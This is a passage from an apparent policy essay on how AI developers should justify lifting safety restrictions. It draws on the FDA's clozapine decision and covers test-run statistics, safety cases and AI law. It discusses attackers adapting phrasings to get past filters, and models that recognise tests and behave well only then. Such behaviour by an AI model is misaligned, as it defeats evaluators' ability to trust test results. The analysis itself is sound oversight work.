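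The letter's best argument is that employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. This holds even if the dismissals were fair. Fewer conversations would also weaken outside evaluation, because evaluators depend on staff to explain what they are looking at and point out what they have missed.

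The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR one of four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI published no check of this kind when it restarted its largest run in August.

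Evaluators still have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

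The rules for one assessor, Apollo Research, are especially restrictive for employees who want to raise a concern. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

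## What would make lifting a restriction credible to outsiders

OpenAI's new assessors can see some of what happens inside the company. Everyone else has to judge a decision to lift a restriction from what the developer publishes, and in most of the 20 cases that wasn't enough to tell whether the decision was safe. Six things would make such a decision easier to trust:

1. The developer publishes an exit condition before it has the results.
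2. Its evidence concerns the harm that the restriction exists to prevent.
3. Outsiders test the change, with enough access and the freedom to publish.
4. The developer records who made the decision and who disagreed.
5. It lifts the restriction in stages and states what would make it reverse course.
6. It reports what happened afterwards.

The more harm a change could do, and the harder it is to reverse, the more of the six a developer should meet. Anthropic needed almost no evidence to start telling users about its hidden limit on Fable 5, because the limit stayed in force. In medicine, a public body recently met much of the list.

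### How the US drug regulator lifted a restriction on clozapine

Clozapine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In Finland in 1975, soon after the drug was introduced, 17 patients developed an extreme form of the condition and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*).

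The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. From 2015, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a single national programme, and in principle a pharmacy had to check a patient's blood count before handing over the drug. The FDA ended that programme in 2025, removing the mandatory reporting and checking, but it still advises doctors to test patients' blood on the same schedule.

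The agency announced its review in September 2023. The FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) shows that it named three studies, and what each would examine, while all three were still running. It wanted to know whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how consistently they tested patients. The agency's slides for a public meeting, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024), give the main results:

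- **The risk remained.** Among 6,488 patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. The danger was greatest in the first three months.
- **Blood tests mattered.** Before routine monitoring, between 35% and 44% of severe cases were fatal. With monitoring, the figure was 6% or less.
- **Doctors had other sources of information.** Medical training, treatment guidelines and reference works now covered the risk.
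- **Testing was patchy.** In two large sets of records, about 20% of patients had no blood test in the first six months, when the rules called for one every week.

The last result could mean that the programme achieved little, or that testing would get even worse without it. The FDA couldn't tell which, because technical failures and worries about patients' access had kept it from ever fully enforcing the programme. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that strict checking would have stopped 52% of patients from getting their medicine.

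On 19 November 2024 the FDA put the question to 15 outside advisers, after 29 members of the public had spoken. In separate 14 to 1 votes, the advisers said safe use didn't require the programme's reporting and checking of blood tests or its training for doctors. They didn't vote on ending the whole programme. Walter Dunn cast the only dissenting vote both times (Healio, 2024). According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), the dissenting view was that the checks could still be useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

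The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part on 24 February 2025, and the FDA (2025) gives 13 June as the programme's formal end.

Outsiders could see the flaws in the process. The FDA never said in advance what results would justify ending the programme. In its briefing document, it claimed that full enforcement could have delayed or denied treatment to more than 45,000 patients a year. In a published correction, the FDA (2024) replaced this with the claim that exceptions to the rules had allowed 64,208 patients to get the drug. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a survey of doctors who prescribe the drug, found that two-thirds of respondents thought the programme did more good than harm, a much more favourable view than the advisers took.

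AI differs from clozapine in several ways that make the FDA's procedure easier for developers to copy than its evidence. A developer usually judges the safety of its own product, whereas the FDA doesn't sell clozapine. The agency had 20 years of data on a drug that stays the same, but developers replace their models within months. Patients who take clozapine bear the risk themselves and stand to benefit, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk. Attackers also look for ways around an AI filter, a problem that doesn't arise when doctors use blood tests to detect neutropenia.

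### Setting the exit condition in advance

If a company sets its standard after seeing its test results, it can choose one that the results already meet, and outsiders may suspect that it did. Anthropic could have avoided this suspicion about Fable 5's biology filter by announcing in June that it would narrow the filter once a new version missed fewer than 1% of harmful requests written by outside experts, and no more of them than the old version missed.

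A developer that commits to a condition in advance may choose a poor test. For example, a condition based on Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests would have been useless. A developer should therefore be free to replace a condition, provided it does so publicly, explains why, and hasn't yet run the new test.

A harder problem is that strict conditions can discourage caution. Williams and Freund saw this in Anthropic's old promise to pause. Conditions for lifting a restriction could have a similar effect, because a company that expects trouble lifting a restriction may never impose it.

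A grace period would let a developer restrict a model immediately and publish an exit condition later, within, say, 30 days. This would have suited OpenAI in August 2026, when it had good reason to pause training before it knew what would make restarting safe.

### Measuring the harm behind the restriction

The inconvenience a restriction causes is easy to count, so developers tend to have good data on blocked requests but poor data on the harm prevented. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks on Fable 5, for example, was a figure about blocked requests. Gathering better evidence takes more work, because someone has to write realistic dangerous requests, judge the answers and keep both secure.

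Some harms are so rare or so terrible that nobody will ever have direct data on them. If a developer had to show how many epidemics a filter had prevented, it could never change the filter. But it can measure steps toward the harm, such as whether the model gives a novice usable laboratory instructions. Similarly, the FDA couldn't measure how many lives the clozapine programme had saved, so it looked at whether doctors knew about the risk and ordered the tests.

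The burden a restriction imposes is still relevant to whether it should be lifted. In a survey that the FDA considered, 60% of responding doctors said the programme's requirements had often delayed treatment, and untreated schizophrenia is dangerous too. A developer can similarly argue that a restriction keeps patients from getting answers to medical questions, as long as it doesn't present this as evidence that lifting the restriction is safe.

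### Letting outsiders test and publish

Outside testers need to try the system both as customers will use it and with its filters switched off, so they can tell whether its safety comes from the model or the filters. They also need more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra.

Outside testers' freedom to publish their findings matters just as much. The public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic's description. In June 2026 Anthropic promised its government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. These commitments are useful, but they don't include publishing the results.

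All this takes time and creates some risk of leaks. Anthropic has also argued that wider outside review isn't feasible yet because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a developer could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. That seems right, although an organisation that depends on a developer for income or access has a reason to go easy on that developer. Someone other than the developer's management should choose the testers, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do to some extent for reviews of Risk Reports.

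### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose an outside tester sends harmful requests to a filter, and the filter blocks every one. How low is its miss rate? A simple rule gives a rough answer: after *n* independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests that the filter misses. It catches a single request with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent requests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
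2. Find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If the filter misses one request, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs roughly 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

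Comparing an old filter with a new one can take thousands of harmful test requests. If the old filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the new one misses 2%, a tester who gives each filter its own random sample needs about 2,300 requests per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sending the same requests to both filters usually reduces that number.

The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from the requests the filter will face. Suppose a tester takes ten known tricks and words each one in 30 ways. If the filter catches either every wording of a trick or none, the 300 requests amount to only ten independent trials. Even if the filter catches them all, the tester can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 26%.

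#### Attackers and models that adapt

Random testing can miss weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a filter, a tester who tries 300 random phrasings has a 74% chance of finding no weakness. An attacker can keep trying, learn from each refusal, and reuse whatever works. Once the attacker finds a reliable phrasing, the filter's miss rate for that person is close to 100%, even though the tester correctly reported a very low average.

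The same limit applies to the 99% block rate of Anthropic's repaired Fable 5 filter. For adaptive attacks, it is more useful to report how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked, what feedback they received and how far they got. A severity score like the one Anthropic has drafted can then help compare what they found.

The calculation can also be wrong if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would then fail only 0.5% of tests, and would have about a 22% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it recognised every test, even a long run of clean results would give no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

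This is a practical concern, since Astra's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real tasks and checking behaviour after release, but running more artificial tests won't fix it.

### Recording who decided and who disagreed

The FDA's minutes list the advisers, give the vote count and summarise the arguments on both sides. OpenAI published no such record for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close.

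Dissenters can also suggest a better option. Dunn suggested keeping some checks for the first 18 weeks, which would have concentrated the burden when the risk was highest. The FDA didn't adopt the suggestion, but if a rise in early deaths is later found, people will know which alternative to reconsider.

If a company publishes internal disagreement, employees may soften their objections for fear of seeing them in a newspaper or hearing them in court. The FDA's advisers faced less risk because they didn't work for the agency. After the dismissals of October 2026, OpenAI's staff might reasonably be nervous. A company could publish the vote and the arguments without names, and give the full record to its board and an outside reviewer. That protects employees better than full publication, though in a small team colleagues may still guess who said what.

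### Lifting in stages, with a way back

A small first stage limits the damage if the developer has made a mistake. The FDA relaxed clozapine's testing schedule in stages long before it ended the testing programme. At first, patients needed weekly tests for as long as they took the drug. Later they could switch to tests every two weeks after six months of treatment, and later still to monthly tests after a year.

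A developer could give a looser filter to 1% of users, then to 10%, and state what would make it stop the rollout. For example, it might restore the old filter within a day if reviewers confirmed that anyone had obtained usable instructions for a weapon. OpenAI already has a precise rule of this kind for pausing activity after a suspected security breach. Most users would have to wait longer for the change, and the developer would have to run two versions at once.

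A trial also has to be large enough to detect the harm. If a change leads to one serious incident per 100,000 users, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of showing none. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the change is safe. As the staged release of GPT-2 showed, the developer should also compare each stage with the situation before the first stage.

Some changes can't be undone. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or make someone forget how to build a weapon. In those cases a trigger for reimposing the restriction offers little protection, so the developer needs more of the evidence before the first stage.

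### Reporting what happened afterwards

A decision to lift a restriction includes a prediction that the harm will stay low, and someone should check that prediction. A follow-up study can easily fail to do this, as research on clozapine illustrates. Preusch and colleagues found that after the FDA changed its restrictions on the drug, the average monthly rate of new prescriptions rose from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 eligible patients. But the number of new prescriptions fell slightly, from 154 a month to 140, because the database covered far fewer patients by the end. The researchers warn readers to look at both figures. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the FDA's decision caused the rate to rise.

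More importantly, it measured prescriptions, not cases of neutropenia or deaths. It therefore helps to show whether the change improved access, as intended, but not whether the change was safe. A developer that loosened a filter and then reported happier users would likewise provide no evidence about safety.

Following up after a restriction is lifted is harder for AI because successful misuse usually stays hidden. A report of no known incidents may mean only that nobody noticed them. Monitoring more closely can mean keeping more of users' conversations, which reduces their privacy. A developer can partly address these problems by rerunning the original tests on a fixed date, adding newly discovered attacks, and publishing the results even if they are bad.

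### Writing a safety case for removing a safeguard

A safety case would bring much of this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how AI researchers took up the idea, and how the UK AI Security Institute made it a research topic in 2024 and has since drafted templates.

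Safety cases for AI usually rest on one or more of three arguments. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument is that the model might be able to, but safeguards would prevent it. An alignment argument is that the model wouldn't try. The alignment argument is the hardest to support, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that no known alignment case would cover every setting in which customers might use a model.

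The same work shows why the setting matters, using a safety case that Google DeepMind presented as an inability argument even though it partly assumed that people would oversee the model. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight, so the conclusion may no longer hold. The work recommends tying a developer's evidence to an identified configuration of the system, so that customers can tell when a change has made that evidence out of date.

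Removing a safeguard is exactly this kind of change. Any part of the old case that relied on the safeguard loses its support, even if the model is the same. A developer could write the new case in five steps:

1. Describe the safeguard, the harm it exists to prevent, and the exact version of the system.
2. List every claim in the existing safety case that depends on it.
3. For each claim, show that another safeguard does the same job or that the original one wasn't needed.
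4. Estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the risk before the developer first loosened anything.
5. State what would make the case invalid, such as a more capable model or a new jailbreak, and who is responsible for watching for it.

Anthropic's narrower biology filter would be a good subject for a safety case. The main claim might be that Fable 5 still gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. To support it, Anthropic would have to show that the newly allowed topics exclude the dangerous steps, that attackers can't disguise requests for those steps as homework or medical questions, and that the older weapons classifiers catch what the new filter misses.

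The last of these claims needs care. If the new filter missed 10% of harmful requests and the older classifiers independently missed 5%, only 0.5% would get past both. But if the same disguises fooled both, as many as 5% could get through. Separate test scores for each filter would not show how many requests get past both. In a safety case, Anthropic would have to say which it believes and why.

OpenAI already writes something fairly close to a safety case, called a Safeguards Report. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the report should list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, match each to specific safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI could write a similar report whenever it removes a safeguard and let an outsider read the full version.

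One weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the change approved, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look solid. To counter this, a developer could pay a second team to write the best case against the change, then publish a summary of both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticises much alignment work for giving too little attention to how risks change over a system's life. A safety case that nobody updates after launch would be of little use when the company later decides to remove a filter.

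### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

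This duty to explain a change is fairly light. The company can publish its reasons after the change, and it doesn't have to include test results or get anyone's approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the act doesn't define "material modification". The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a justification containing one could itself break the law, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

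Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company under these rules.

Many of the restrictions in the 20 cases also fall outside the act. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Rules about erotica, emotional reliance or election campaigning would rarely qualify, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including much military work.

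It is less clear whether a developer must report changes to its filters. It must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it sets its own criteria for when a modification is large enough. Loosening a classifier without changing the model itself may not count.

#### Which document counts as the framework

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document for legal purposes that is separate from their main safety policy. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

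It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required Anthropic to justify its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic published its reasons anyway. But if only the compliance document counts, a company could weaken its better-known policy without having to justify the change, as long as the compliance document didn't contain the same promise. The same question will arise when OpenAI finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

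Public disputes so far have been about whether OpenAI followed its rules, not whether it properly justified changing them. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI defended itself by citing a clarification of its framework in the model's safety report. Such a clarification can narrow a rule as effectively as an edit, and nobody has established whether it would count as a material modification.

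The group made another complaint in September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it will place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control, but it hadn't published tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 also failed to cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law as a first step. In its approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The report concludes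 that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that would do the checking.

#### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to record how and why they change their safety frameworks and send each updated version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. This gives a regulator the information sooner than California's rule does, though the public may see only a summary.

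New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties to publish and maintain safety rules, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have used any of these laws to challenge a developer for weakening its safety rules.
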